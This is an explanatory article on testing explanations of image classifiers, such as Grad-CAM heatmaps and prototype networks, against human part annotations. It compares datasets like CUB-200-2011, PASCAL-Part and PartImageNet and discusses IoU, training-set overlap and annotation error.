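# Testing neural-network explanations against annotated object parts: datasets, metrics and common errors

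## What an explanation is compared with

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and store what they learn as millions of numerical weights. Nobody can tell from the weights why a network made a particular prediction, so researchers have developed methods that produce explanations. Some of these explanations refer to parts of the object in the picture, such as the head of a bird. People have marked where the parts are in several collections of photographs, so a researcher can compare an explanation with the marked locations and compute a score for how well they match.

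### Filters, feature maps and receptive fields

The example here is a network that identifies birds. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained several such networks on CUB-200-2011, a collection of about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph enters the network at 224 by 224 pixels. The convolutional layers turn it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each cell. Each cell therefore nominally corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

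Each of those numbers comes from a filter, which is one channel of a convolutional layer. A filter is a small array of weights that the network slides across the output of the layer below, and the result is large wherever the local pattern matches the weights. The grid of results is the filter's feature map, which shows where in the image the filter responds. A filter that responded only to striped crowns would have a feature map with high values over the top of the bird's head and values near zero elsewhere. The remaining layers combine all the feature maps into one score per species, and the network predicts the species with the highest score.

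A cell of the grid depends on a wider area of the image than the pixels directly beneath it. This area is the cell's receptive field, and pixels outside it cannot affect the cell. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the simplest case, in which one value depends on a 7-by-7 patch of the image after three layers of 3-by-3 filters, because each layer after the first adds a pixel on every side. Layers that skip positions widen the field faster.

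That calculation gives an upper limit, and the area that affects the unit in practice is smaller. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured it by covering part of an image with a random patch 11 pixels wide, at about 5,000 positions in turn, and recording how much a unit's activation changed each time. They repeated this on the images that activated the unit most strongly and averaged the results. In the last convolutional stage of their two networks, the theoretical field was 195 pixels wide, while the measured one averaged 70 to 72, or about 13% of the area. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain the gap. A central pixel can influence the unit along many more paths through the network than a pixel at the edge, so influence falls off from the centre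 roughly as a bell curve. As layers are added, the theoretical width grows in proportion to their number, but the effective width grows only with the square root of that number.

If the figures from Zhou and colleagues roughly hold for the bird network, even the measured receptive field is more than twice as wide as a 32-pixel cell, so a cell over the eye may be responding to the bill. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) ran classifiers on matched pairs of images, one with a visual cue and one without it. In early layers, the two runs differed mostly at the cue's location, but in later layers a growing share of the difference lay elsewhere. The position of a late activation is therefore imperfect evidence of where in the image the information came from.

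### Four kinds of explanation

The most familiar kind is the heatmap, which gives every pixel or region a score for its importance to a prediction. Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, builds one out of feature maps. For a chosen class, say "clay-colored sparrow", it computes how much the class score would change with a small change at each position of feature map A_k, and averages over positions to get a single weight α_k for that map. The heatmap is then

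ReLU(α_1·A_1 + α_2·A_2 + … ),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. The result is as coarse as the feature maps. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used it had 14 by 14 cells, which software then enlarges and smooths to the size of the photograph. The smooth blob that a reader sees over the sparrow's head holds no more information about location than the 196 numbers behind it.

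A second kind of explanation is a statement about the network rather than a single prediction, namely that a certain filter represents a certain part. Such statements are often false for ordinary filters. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, describe filters that respond to both the head and the tail of an animal. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier matched 51 classes of object but only 22 parts. To get cleaner filters, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, added a term to the training objective that favours feature maps with a single peak on images of one category and no response to images of other categories. The training uses no part annotations, but they can be used to test whether the peak stays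 on the same part from one photograph to the next.

Prototypes are learned example patches. The network of Chen and colleagues has ten for each species and compares every prototype with all 49 cells of the grid. It converts the squared distance d² between prototype and cell into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. It then keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and scores each species by a weighted sum of these values. For one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, a prototype from the head of that species scored 3.954 and a prototype from the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. During training, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest cell from a real training image of the same species, so they can display it as a patch of a photograph. These similarities enter the prediction, so to that extent the explanation is accurate by construction.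 However, the word "head" comes from a person who looks at the patch, and the outline of the patch comes from enlarging a 7-by-7 grid, so it is subject to the uncertainty about receptive fields.

The last kind is a number. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, approximate the class score y for a given image as a sum over filters,

y ≈ g_1·x_1 + g_2·x_2 + … + b,

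where x_d is the strength of filter d's response, g_d the sensitivity of the score to that response, and b a constant. The product g_d·x_d is the filter's contribution. Once people have assigned a part name to each filter, the method can report part contributions: in their illustration a head filter contributes 2.32% and a feet filter 0.72%. A heatmap can show that the head matters more than the feet, but it does not put the matter in these terms.

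### Masks, boxes and keypoints

A part annotation is a human record of where a named part lies in an image. It can be a mask, a box or a keypoint, and Zhang, Wu and Zhu used a dataset of each. Pascal VOC Part has masks, which are sets of pixels marked as belonging to a part. The ILSVRC 2013 DET Animal-Part dataset has boxes, which are rectangles drawn around the heads and legs of 30 kinds of animal. CUB-200-2011 has keypoints, which are single points at the centres of 15 bird parts. A mask records a part's extent and shape, while a box records only its extent and includes any background inside the rectangle. A keypoint doesn't record extent. With one, a researcher can tell that a heatmap's peak lies 12 pixels from the centre of the bill, but not whether the peak is on the bill.

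The usual score for regions is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the mask of a bird's head has 900 pixels, the brightest region of a heatmap has 1,600, and 600 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 900 + 1,600 − 600 = 1,900 pixels, so the IoU is 600/1,900, or about 0.32. Identical regions score 1, and regions that do not overlap score 0. A small part can score low even when the heatmap marks the best available grid cell. If an eye of 100 pixels lies wholly inside a marked 32-by-32 cell, which has 1,024 pixels, the IoU is below 0.1.

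A good IoU value depends on the task. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) counts a predicted box as correct only if its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* uses a threshold of 0.04 for matching a filter to a concept.

### Two things called "ground truth"

Researchers call part annotations "ground truth", which is a fair name when it refers to the location of a part. An annotator marks the head in the photograph without reference to any classifier, so the same mask can be used for every classifier tested on the image.

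An annotator cannot tell from a photograph what a particular classifier used to reach its prediction. Finding out requires measurements on the model, such as how far the score falls when someone removes the head from the image. Two networks can give the same answer for the same sparrow, one using the head and the other the wing bars, and the part masks will be identical for both.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The paper is about language models, but researchers who work on images now use these terms too. For explanations that refer to parts, plausibility is how well they agree with what people mark or expect, and faithfulness is how well they agree with what the model computed. An explanation can have either property without the other.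 According to the paper, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because people will believe it.

The largest survey of the field, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), treats agreement with part annotations as evidence of plausibility. It collects 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations and sorts the proposals into 41 groups. Comparison with a ground-truth dataset is the most common, with 119 references; the next has 75. The survey's online catalogue, hosted by the German research centre DFKI, separates two kinds of ground-truth dataset. In a synthetic dataset, the designer sets the rule that links image to label, ideally so that each label has only one valid reason, and agreement with that reason is evidence of faithfulness (the survey calls it "fidelity"). In a human-annotated dataset, the reference comes from people's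 judgement, and agreement with it is evidence of plausibility.

The catalogue also distinguishes annotations made to show what people consider relevant to a decision from existing masks and boxes that researchers reuse. Most part annotations are of the second kind. In CUB-200-2011, for example, annotators marked where the bills and wings were, but not which of those parts identifies the species.

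According to the catalogue, all such comparisons assume that a model that predicts accurately does so for the intended reasons. Under that assumption, any mismatch between heatmap and mask is an error in the heatmap. Dembinsky and colleagues consider this assumption unjustified, and they warn that an accurate explanation of a model that predicts for odd reasons will get a low score. The catalogue repeats a recommendation to score only images that the model classifies correctly and with confidence. This excludes ordinary classification errors, but it does not justify the assumption, because a model can be right and confident for unexpected reasons. Zhang and Zhu describe a network that predicts from a photograph of a face whether the person is wearing lipstick. When researchers masked the mouth or pasted in a different one, the network's lipstick score hardly changed. The network was relying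 on other features of the face, such as the eyes, that tend to accompany lipstick in the training images.

### Water instead of ducks

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) studies methods that try to locate an object after training on image labels alone. It considers an ideal heatmap that gives each image patch the true probability that a picture containing such a patch is a picture of a duck. Most duck pictures contain water, and many don't show the feet, so a patch of water can be better evidence for "duck" than a patch showing feet. If, for illustration, the probabilities were 0.9 for the head, 0.7 for water and 0.4 for feet, a threshold of 0.8 would keep the head but lose the feet, while a threshold of 0.3 would keep the feet but also the water. No threshold would separate the whole duck from the background. The paper proves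 that such a threshold exists only if every cue on the object predicts the label at least as well as every cue in the background. For a classifier that has learned these probabilities, a faithful heatmap would therefore score water higher than feet.

Researchers built the Waterbirds dataset around this problem by pasting birds from CUB-200-2011 onto backgrounds of land or water. The classifier only has to separate waterbirds from landbirds. According to the counts in *SwordBench* (2026), 1,057 of the training set's waterbirds (95%) appear on water, as do 184 landbirds. A classifier that answered "waterbird" whenever it detected water would be right on 85% of the training images with water backgrounds, but on only 22% of the test images with water backgrounds, which show 642 waterbirds and 2,255 landbirds. Networks learn this shortcut to some degree. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious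 Correlations* (2024) shows Grad-CAM heatmaps that concentrate on the background for a conventionally trained network on a random selection of test images.

Suppose someone scores heatmaps for such a classifier against part masks. On the 7-by-7 grid, the bird's parts fill 9 cells and water fills 18 others. A heatmap that marks exactly the water cells shares none with the bird, so its IoU is 0. A heatmap that marks a 12-cell block containing the whole bird has an IoU of 9/12, or 0.75. A classifier that relies on the bird could also produce either heatmap, which makes four cases.

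| Classifier relies on | Heatmap marks | IoU with the bird's parts | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | bird | 0.75 | yes |
| bird | water | 0 | no |
| water | bird | 0.75 | no |
| water | water | 0 | yes |

The IoU depends only on what the heatmap marks, so a misleading explanation of a bad classifier can score as well as a good explanation of a sound one. If the classifier relies on water, the explanation method with the higher score is the wrong choice.

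Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, give grounds for thinking that some popular heatmap methods mark much the same areas whatever the classifier relies on. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, with the watermark on half of each, and with no watermark. The first group of networks did use the watermark, since their accuracy (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it carried no information about the animal. Yet five heatmap methods marked the watermark in all three groups, including the networks trained without it. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance that the methods gave to that area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The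 heatmaps resembled the output of a plain edge-detection filter, which involves no classifier.

A bird usually has sharper edges than the water around it, so a method that follows edges would tend to mark the bird. It would score well against the part masks even if the classifier had learned only water. Clark and colleagues did not include Grad-CAM among their five methods, and the Waterbirds heatmaps suggest that Grad-CAM can mark the background when the classifier relies on the background, so this problem may not affect every method.

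## Choosing a dataset with annotated parts

The dataset must first contain the kinds of objects the classifier recognises. Testing explanations of a network that identifies bird species requires photographs of birds. If the network recognises the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train many classifiers, the test images must come from those categories. The choice then depends on which parts people marked and in what form, and on whether the network was trained on the same photographs. Most of the datasets below were originally made for programs that find or outline parts, so each suits some tests of explanations but not others.

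### Birds

CUB-200-2011 is the usual choice for birds. Wah, Branson and colleagues collected its 11,788 photographs of 200 species through Flickr image searches (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). Most species have about 60 photographs. For each photograph, five crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk clicked on 15 parts and noted which were visible. The published keypoint for each part is the median of the five positions. Every photograph also has a box around the bird and 312 yes-or-no attributes, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of one part, such as the colour of the belly. The version that TensorFlow distributes has 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images.

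All 200 species share one list of parts, so a researcher can check whether a filter or a prototype activates near the same part on a pelican as on a sparrow. The keypoints also make it possible to measure the distance from a heatmap's peak to any part, but not to compute an IoU. If an explanation mentions a blue belly, the attributes can be used to check the colour as well as the location. The visibility notes are easy to overlook but necessary, because a bird photographed from the left may have no visible right wing, and a test should leave that wing out rather than count it as missed.

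NABirds, a larger dataset of North American birds, also has part keypoints and could be used to check whether a result holds beyond CUB. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured the accuracy of a part-based classifier on 11 datasets, including NABirds and PartImageNet, but scored its parts against human annotations only on CUB. Their scores follow measures from earlier work on CUB, which makes comparison easy. It is still unknown whether the parts would match the anatomy of a dog or a lizard as well.

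### Masks for 20 kinds of object

PASCAL-Part adds part masks for the objects in PASCAL VOC 2010, a collection of photographs from an object-detection competition. The public download has annotations for the 10,103 training and validation images but not for the 9,637 test images. Comparisons that list about 19,000 images for the dataset, such as the one in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), appear to include the test images.

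The part list is detailed for some of the 20 classes and empty for others. A bird has 13 parts, with separate masks for the left and right eye, wing, leg and foot. A horse has 21, including each hoof. A bottle has only a body and a cap. Boats have no consistent set of parts, so the annotators drew only their outline.

Masks allow the widest range of tests. A researcher can compute an IoU, measure how much of a heatmap falls inside a part, or remove exactly the part's pixels and run the classifier again. Masks can also be converted to boxes or keypoints. *Learning Semantic Part-Based Models from Google Images* (2016) describes fitting a box around each PASCAL-Part mask, and the centre of a mask can serve as a keypoint.

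Many studies of parts use only six of PASCAL-Part's classes, which together have 107 parts: bird, cat, cow, dog, horse and sheep. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017) chose them in *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning* because animals' bodies bend, so a head can appear almost anywhere in the picture and at any angle. This makes animals a harder test than rigid objects such as buses. Before PASCAL-Part, the project *Strong Supervision for Part Based Models* at KTH in Sweden had already marked up to nine parts on the same six animals.

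Other studies use different subsets of PASCAL-Part. *Learning Semantic Part-Based Models from Google Images* keeps nine classes with three parts each, while *'Part'ly first among equals* (2016) selects 12 classes, partly because they also appear in a collection of sketches. Two scores on PASCAL-Part may therefore cover rather different objects, so a report should list its classes and parts. It should also average scores within each class first, then across classes. *PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that the largest PASCAL-Part class has about nine times as many images as the median class, so a plain average over images mostly describes the common classes.

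### Heads and front legs of 30 animals

Zhang and colleagues also wanted more kinds of animal than PASCAL-Part offers, so they built the ILSVRC 2013 DET Animal-Part dataset. They took 30 of the 200 categories in ILSVRC 2013 DET, the object-detection set of the ImageNet competition, and drew boxes around the heads and the front legs or feet. The animals include tigers, elephants, frogs, lobsters and goldfish, though goldfish have results only for heads.

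The dataset is useful because a researcher can ask the same question about 30 different animals. Heads probably give a fairer comparison than front legs, since the label "front leg" covers limbs as different as a tiger's and a lobster's.

Having only two parts is a more serious limit. If a heatmap peaks on a zebra's rump, the peak is outside both part boxes and scores the same as a peak on the grass. The detection set also provides a box around each whole animal, which separates most of these cases. Peaks inside the animal's box but outside both part boxes are worth counting separately, because they may well lie on a part that nobody marked.

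Zhang and colleagues used CUB alongside the other two datasets and wanted a head for every animal, so they used the forehead keypoint for the birds. A "head" result that pools the three datasets therefore mixes masks, boxes and a point on the forehead.

### ImageNet's own categories

For an ordinary ImageNet classifier, PartImageNet (He et al.) was long the main option. It contains 24,095 images from 158 ImageNet classes, with 111,960 annotated part masks, or between four and five per image on average. Non-rigid objects, mostly animals, make up 118 of the classes.

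The classes fall into 11 groups, and each group has one short list of parts. Quadrupeds have a head, body, foot and tail, snakes only a head and body, and cars a body, tyre and side mirror. The horns of a ram count as part of its head. The shared lists make it easy to compare classes within a group, but an explanation that names a bird's bill or eye has no matching label, because the bird list has only head, body, wing, foot and tail. *SPIN* (2024) partly addresses this by adding 206 categories of smaller parts on 10,387 of the images.

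Published counts of part categories may not be comparable. The 11 lists contain 40 labels in total, but Li and colleagues report 609 part categories for PartImageNet, apparently because they count the head of each class separately.

PartImageNet++, by Li and colleagues, covers all 1,000 ImageNet categories, with 100 images per category and 406,364 masks in total. Annotators marked 910 categories from scratch, and the other 90 keep their PartImageNet annotations. To choose the parts, Li and colleagues consulted Wikidata, a public database of facts, and where that didn't settle the question, they asked volunteers which parts mattered for recognising the object. The dataset distinguishes 3,308 parts, counted separately for each category.

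The annotation rules require the masks to cover the whole object, at least for the 910 new categories, so any unmarked pixel is background. This is not true of the Animal-Part boxes, where an unmarked pixel can belong to the object. However, 46% of the images have only one or two masks. Some objects are not divided at all, such as the flatworm, whose single "part" is the whole animal. A high score on such a category shows only that the explanation found the object, so a study of parts should leave these categories out.

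### Household objects and other concepts

*PACO* (2023) covers 75 kinds of common object. According to a comparison by Li and colleagues, it has about 76,700 images and 641,400 part masks, more masks than PartImageNet++. Each of its 456 labels names both an object and a part, because the same part can look very different on different objects. It also treats the parts of each object in a picture as separate instances, so if a picture shows two mugs, a researcher can check whether an explanation marks the handle of the right one.

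The Broden collection combines PASCAL-Part with other datasets whose annotations cover whole objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. It is useful when a researcher does not know whether a filter represents a part or something else. A supposed "wing filter", for example, might match a striped texture better than a wing. When an explanation is already about a part, one of the dedicated part datasets gives a more direct test.

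### Which photographs get in

PartImageNet is not a random sample of ImageNet, because He and colleagues dropped images in which an obstruction or an awkward viewpoint left no proper parts to mark, and images with more than one object that qualified for annotation. The second rule removed many bottle images, since bottles often stand in groups.

The rule is convenient because every mask in an image belongs to the same object, so there is no doubt about which animal's head an explanation should highlight. But it leaves few hard cases in the test. The test cannot show whether a heatmap separates one dog from another, and it omits the photographs in which evidence other than parts is most useful to a classifier. If branches hide most of a bird, the foliage may be the best evidence left, and an explanation method that does well on clearly visible birds may do badly there.

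PartImageNet++ is less strict about how many objects an image can contain. If an image had several objects of the target category, annotators marked all of them and treated everything else as background. Li and colleagues still discarded 37,505 low-quality images while collecting 91,000 new ones, so the discarded images made up roughly 29% of the combined total. The *PartImageNet++ Dataset* download lists the rejected images, so a researcher can run the same classifier on them and see whether its accuracy differs from that on the retained images.

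Cropping also changes the test. Zhang and colleagues cropped each animal to its bounding box and enlarged the crop to the network's input size, so that they could measure how well a method finds parts separately from how well it finds animals.

Cropping images to the object's bounding box makes hits easier. Suppose a bird's head covers 2% of a photograph and the box around the bird covers 25%. After cropping, the head covers 8% of the image, so a peak placed at random lands on it four times as often. Scores from cropped and uncropped images are not comparable unless each is reported with its own chance level.

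Cropping to the object also removes most of the background, which largely prevents the kind of problem Waterbirds illustrates, where a classifier relies on the water around a bird. Tomczyk and colleagues crop to the object too. They suggest this as one reason their model falls behind some competitors on general objects, since the competitors can use the surroundings, which may help with ships and aircraft. A good compromise is to keep two versions of each image, as *'Part'ly first among equals* does, with one tight crop and one that includes some of the surroundings. If the explanations score much better on the tight crops, cropping accounts for part of that score.

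### Photographs the network has already seen

Researchers usually build an image classifier by taking a network pretrained on ImageNet or a larger collection and training it further on their own images. A photograph in the test set may therefore have been in the pretraining set.

Some CUB images also appear in ImageNet. Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns of this at the top of the dataset's page and advises caution with any network pretrained on ImageNet or on other images from Flickr. The official split into training and test images does not prevent this overlap, because it only separates CUB images from one another.

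Li and colleagues give an example of how much overlap can matter. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and its validation images come from ImageNet's training set. An earlier classifier had learned partly from a million synthetic images, made by a generator trained on the full ImageNet training set, including those validation images. The classifier's accuracy was 65.2% on the Tiny-ImageNet validation images, but 57.6% when Li and colleagues tested it on images from ImageNet's real validation set. Part of the drop may come from the change of images, but 7.6 points is larger than many differences between competing methods.

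Those figures are for accuracy, and overlap may not affect explanation scores to the same degree. It could still affect them, because a network that has memorised a photograph may recognise it by an accidental detail that it would not use on other images. The safest approach is to score the overlapping and new images separately. To find the overlap, a researcher can run a near-duplicate detector, which finds copies even after resizing or cropping. *Learning Semantic Part-Based Models from Google Images* reports that such a check found none of its web images in PASCAL-Part.

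A standard ImageNet classifier has trained on most of the images in PartImageNet, and very probably on all of them. He and colleagues took the images from the 2012 edition of ImageNet but did not say which subset they used. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per category, so it could supply at most 7,900 images for PartImageNet's 158 categories. PartImageNet has 24,095 images, so at least two thirds came from outside the validation set. Li and colleagues also state that every annotated image in PartImageNet++ belongs to ImageNet's training set, including those in the 90 categories they took over from PartImageNet.

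This includes the images labelled as PartImageNet's test set. The online repository of He, Yang and colleagues offers two splits of the dataset, both meant for new models trained on PartImageNet itself. The training and test sets contain different images of the same classes in the first split and entirely different classes in the second, which suits research on learning from a few examples. Researchers who want to explain the predictions of a newly trained classifier need the first split, because a classifier cannot predict a class it never learned.

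PartImageNet++ has the same problem across all 1,000 categories. All of its annotated images, including the tenth set aside for validation, come from ImageNet's training set. ImageNet's validation set, on which researchers normally measure accuracy, has no part annotations. Someone who wants to test explanations on unseen images can train a new classifier without the 100,000 annotated images. This removes only about 8% of the 1.3 million training images, but the training requires substantial computation.

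It is harder to tell whether the Animal-Part dataset shares images with ImageNet's training set. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) describes the detection set's training images as drawn from the same distribution as ImageNet's classification images, and *DeepID-Net* (2014) describes the 2014 edition's training images as drawn from the classification dataset itself. The detection set's validation and test images do not overlap with its training images. Zhang and colleagues don't say which of these subsets they annotated, and the network they studied had been pretrained on 1.3 million ImageNet images. Anyone who reuses their boxes should first compare the image files with ImageNet's training set.

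### When no dataset fits

There may be no suitable dataset for a classifier of car models or another specialised subject. Bird classifiers have the same problem if the test needs regions, because CUB marks parts only as points. Marking every image by hand takes a long time. Annotating the 91,000 images in PartImageNet++ took about 8,000 hours, or a little over five minutes each, and at that rate CUB would take about 1,000 hours.

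Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, labeled parts in only some of the images and used a program to copy the labels to the rest. They wanted explanations that cover a whole class of images and list the parts sufficient for a prediction, such as a bird's head, wing and beak. They annotated a random 15% of each class in CUB and in Stanford Cars, a collection of 16,185 photographs of 196 kinds of car. For CUB, that is about nine photographs for a typical species and roughly 1,770 in total.

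The program handles each unlabelled photograph as follows:

1. It divides the photograph into superpixels, which are small patches of similar colour.
2. It looks for the annotated photograph that resembles it most. This step matters because the matching method works well only on similar images, for instance two birds that face the same way.
3. It takes the centre of each superpixel and searches the annotated photograph for the point that matches best.
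4. It gives the superpixel the part label found at that point.

The third step compares features from several layers of a convolutional network. If f and f′ are the lists of feature values at two points, their similarity in appearance is max(0, cos(f, f′)) raised to a power d. The cosine is 1 when the two lists are proportional, and the power widens the gap between good and mediocre matches. Because appearance alone could match a bird's left foot to its right foot, the method also gives more weight to matches whose shift between the two photographs agrees in distance and direction with that of the others.

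Rathore and Tadepalli measured the method's accuracy on PartImageNet, which already has human annotations. Averaged over the 158 classes, the method labeled 84.28% of the superpixels correctly. They give separate results for six classes. Accuracy was highest for sports cars (95.0%) and lowest for Walker hounds (84.1%), with the other four between 86.8% and 91.9%. Cars are probably easier to label than dogs because they do not bend.

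Average accuracy can hide failures on small parts. Suppose a dog covers 100 superpixels and its tail covers four of them. A program that labels the entire tail as body and gets everything else right scores 96%, yet its labels are useless for testing an explanation about tails. Before using transferred labels, a researcher should hold back some of the annotated images and compute accuracy for each part separately.

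The evaluation can also be circular, because the labels depend on a neural network's features. If the network under test confuses wings with bodies and is also used to transfer the labels, the labels may contain the same confusion, making the explanation look better than it is. Using a different network for the transfer reduces this risk, although two networks trained on the same images may share some mistakes.

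Rathore and Tadepalli also used PartImageNet as the annotated set and transferred its labels to other ImageNet images. The same approach could provide part labels for ImageNet's validation set, which has none. Another option is to train a segmentation program on PartImageNet++, as Li and colleagues did to label the remaining training images. They evaluated the program by average precision, which counts a predicted mask as correct only if its IoU with the human mask exceeds a threshold. It scored 64.4 out of 100 at a threshold of 0.5, and 40.7 averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. For both figures, the program was given the object's category and considered only that category's parts. Labels of this quality helped Li and colleagues train a classifier, but errors that average out over a million training images can still determine the score of a single explanation.

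General-purpose tools can produce masks for images that have no part annotations. *Hide and Seek* (2026) created masks for concepts such as "dog" and "bicycle" in photographs that had none. A text-prompted detector drew a box around each concept, and the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation program, turned the box into a mask. The best settings reached a mean IoU of 0.67. Parts are harder to segment than whole objects, however. When Li and colleagues tried SAM on parts, it followed visible edges well but did poorly where one part runs smoothly into the next, as on a camel, and it did not name the parts. A person would have to check and name such masks before they could serve as part annotations.

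### The datasets compared

The last column of the table assumes a classifier that has trained on the standard ImageNet training set.

| Dataset | Annotated images | Object classes | Parts | Form | Suitable tests | Overlap with the classifier's training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 11,788 | 200 bird species | 15 | keypoints with visibility | distance to a part; consistency across species | some |
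| PASCAL-Part | 10,103 | 20, often cut to 6 animals | 13 to 21 per animal | masks | IoU; share of a heatmap inside a part; removal of a part | check for duplicates |
| ILSVRC 2013 DET Animal-Part | part of the detection set | 30 animals | head and front legs | boxes | hits on a head or leg across many animals | possible; compare the files |
| PartImageNet | 24,095 | 158 | 40 labels, 2 to 5 per class | masks | as for PASCAL-Part, with one object per image | most, probably all |
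| PartImageNet++ | 100,000 | 1,000 | 3,308, counted per class | masks | as for PASCAL-Part, over all ImageNet categories | all |
| PACO | about 76,700 | 75 common objects | 456 object-part pairs | masks | parts of a particular object among several | check for duplicates |

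## How annotation errors limit the result

Two people who outline the same wing will not draw exactly the same mask. When an explanation disagrees with a part annotation, some of the disagreement may therefore come from the annotation, and a small difference between two explanations' scores may not show that one is better.

One expert marked and named the objects, and many of their parts, in ADE20K, a collection of about 25,000 photographs of everyday scenes. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) reports that the same expert redid 61 of the images after six months. On average, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label both times. Moved outlines accounted for 5.7% of the pixels, different names (such as "truck" instead of "car") for 6.0%, and objects missing from one of the two versions for 5.9%. Most of the naming errors came from a few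 images. In the median image, 4.8% of the pixels differed because of outlines and only 0.3% because of names.

These figures mostly describe whole objects, since parts cover only about 10% of ADE20K's pixels. The expert also created names as new things appeared, and a fixed list of parts would prevent some of the naming errors. But part annotations have the same kinds of errors. A shifted outline usually lowers a score a little, while a wrong name or a missing label can turn a hit into a miss.

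### Small parts lose more

Suppose two annotators mark the same square part, w pixels wide, and one mask lies s pixels to the right of the other. The strip they share is w − s pixels wide, and together they cover a strip w + s pixels wide, so

IoU = (w − s)/(w + s).

A shift of 5 pixels gives an intersection over union of 95/105, or 0.90, for a part 100 pixels wide, but only 15/25, or 0.60, for a part 20 pixels wide. The second column of the table shows the effect of this shift at four part sizes. The third shows the effect if one annotator instead draws the outline 2 pixels too far out on every side.

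| Size of the part in pixels | IoU after a 5-pixel shift | IoU with a 2-pixel margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 by 100 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 50 by 50 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 20 by 20 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 10 by 10 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

An annotation error's effect on the IoU depends only on its size relative to the part. Shrinking a photograph to fit a network's input shrinks the error and the part by the same factor, so the IoU stays the same.

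Many parts are so small that an annotation error of a few pixels noticeably lowers IoU. In *SPIN*, which adds smaller parts to PartImageNet, 54% of the new masks have an area below 32 by 32 pixels. Shifting a square mask of that size 5 pixels sideways gives an IoU of 0.73 with the original. *SPIN* also tested programs that locate objects and parts from a text prompt. For eight of the ten it analysed, part size accounted for 55% to 76% of the variation in IoU, while whole-object size never accounted for more than about 11%. Annotation error is probably only one reason, because small parts are also harder to find. A lower IoU for eyes than for torsos therefore does not show that an explanation method is worse at eyes.

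### Five clicks per bird part

CUB-200-2011 has keypoints instead of masks, so its annotation errors are measured as distances. Each keypoint is the median of five workers' clicks, which protects against a single bad click. If the five horizontal positions are 101, 103, 104, 106 and 190, the median is 104, whereas the mean is about 121. The median does not protect against a mistake made by three or more workers, such as confusing the bird's left wing with the wing on the left of the picture.

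Wah and colleagues also used the clicks to scale the error in their benchmark for programs that find bird parts. They divide the distance from the predicted point to the keypoint by the standard deviation of the workers' clicks for that part. They cap the error at 5 and also assign a 5 when a program gets a part's visibility wrong. An average worker should score about 1, and the program they tested scored 2.47.

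This unit accounts for some parts having a less obvious centre than others. If the clicks have a standard deviation of 4 pixels for the eye and 16 for the belly, a heatmap peak 12 pixels from the keypoint has an error of 3 on the eye but 0.75 on the belly. On the belly, the peak is about as close as a typical person's click, so there is little reason to prefer another explanation whose peak is 8 pixels away.

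The keypoint is also uncertain. If the clicks follow a bell curve, the median of five clicks has a standard deviation along each axis of about 0.54 times that of a single click. Averaging over thousands of photographs reduces this random error, but not an error that most workers share, such as clicking too low on the belly.

CUB's species labels contain errors too. In *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, Van Horn, Branson and colleagues had experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology check the whole dataset. The experts found 494 wrong labels, which the paper reports as about 4.4% of the images (494 out of 11,788 is 4.2%). Of the mislabelled photographs, 252 showed something outside the 200 species and 242 showed a different one of the 200. The paper also reports that crowd workers had wrongly rejected, on average, 11.6% of the correct photographs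 of a species, and that the hardest images tended to be among those rejected.

A wrong species label does not change where the keypoint for the bill belongs, but it matters when a researcher asks for an explanation of the labelled class. If a photograph of another sparrow is labelled "Brewer's sparrow", a Grad-CAM heatmap for that label shows the evidence for a species that is not in the picture. Scoring only correctly classified images removes most of these cases. Datasets built on ImageNet may have the same problem because they use its class labels. Experts rejected 260 of the 1,294 ImageNet training images labelled "kite" but only 11 of the 1,300 labelled "magpie".

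Van Horn and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels to measure how much labelling errors matter. Making 5% or even 15% of the training labels wrong raised a classifier's error by much less than that. Wrong labels in the test set distorted the measured accuracy considerably more, so when time is limited, it is better to check the test labels first.

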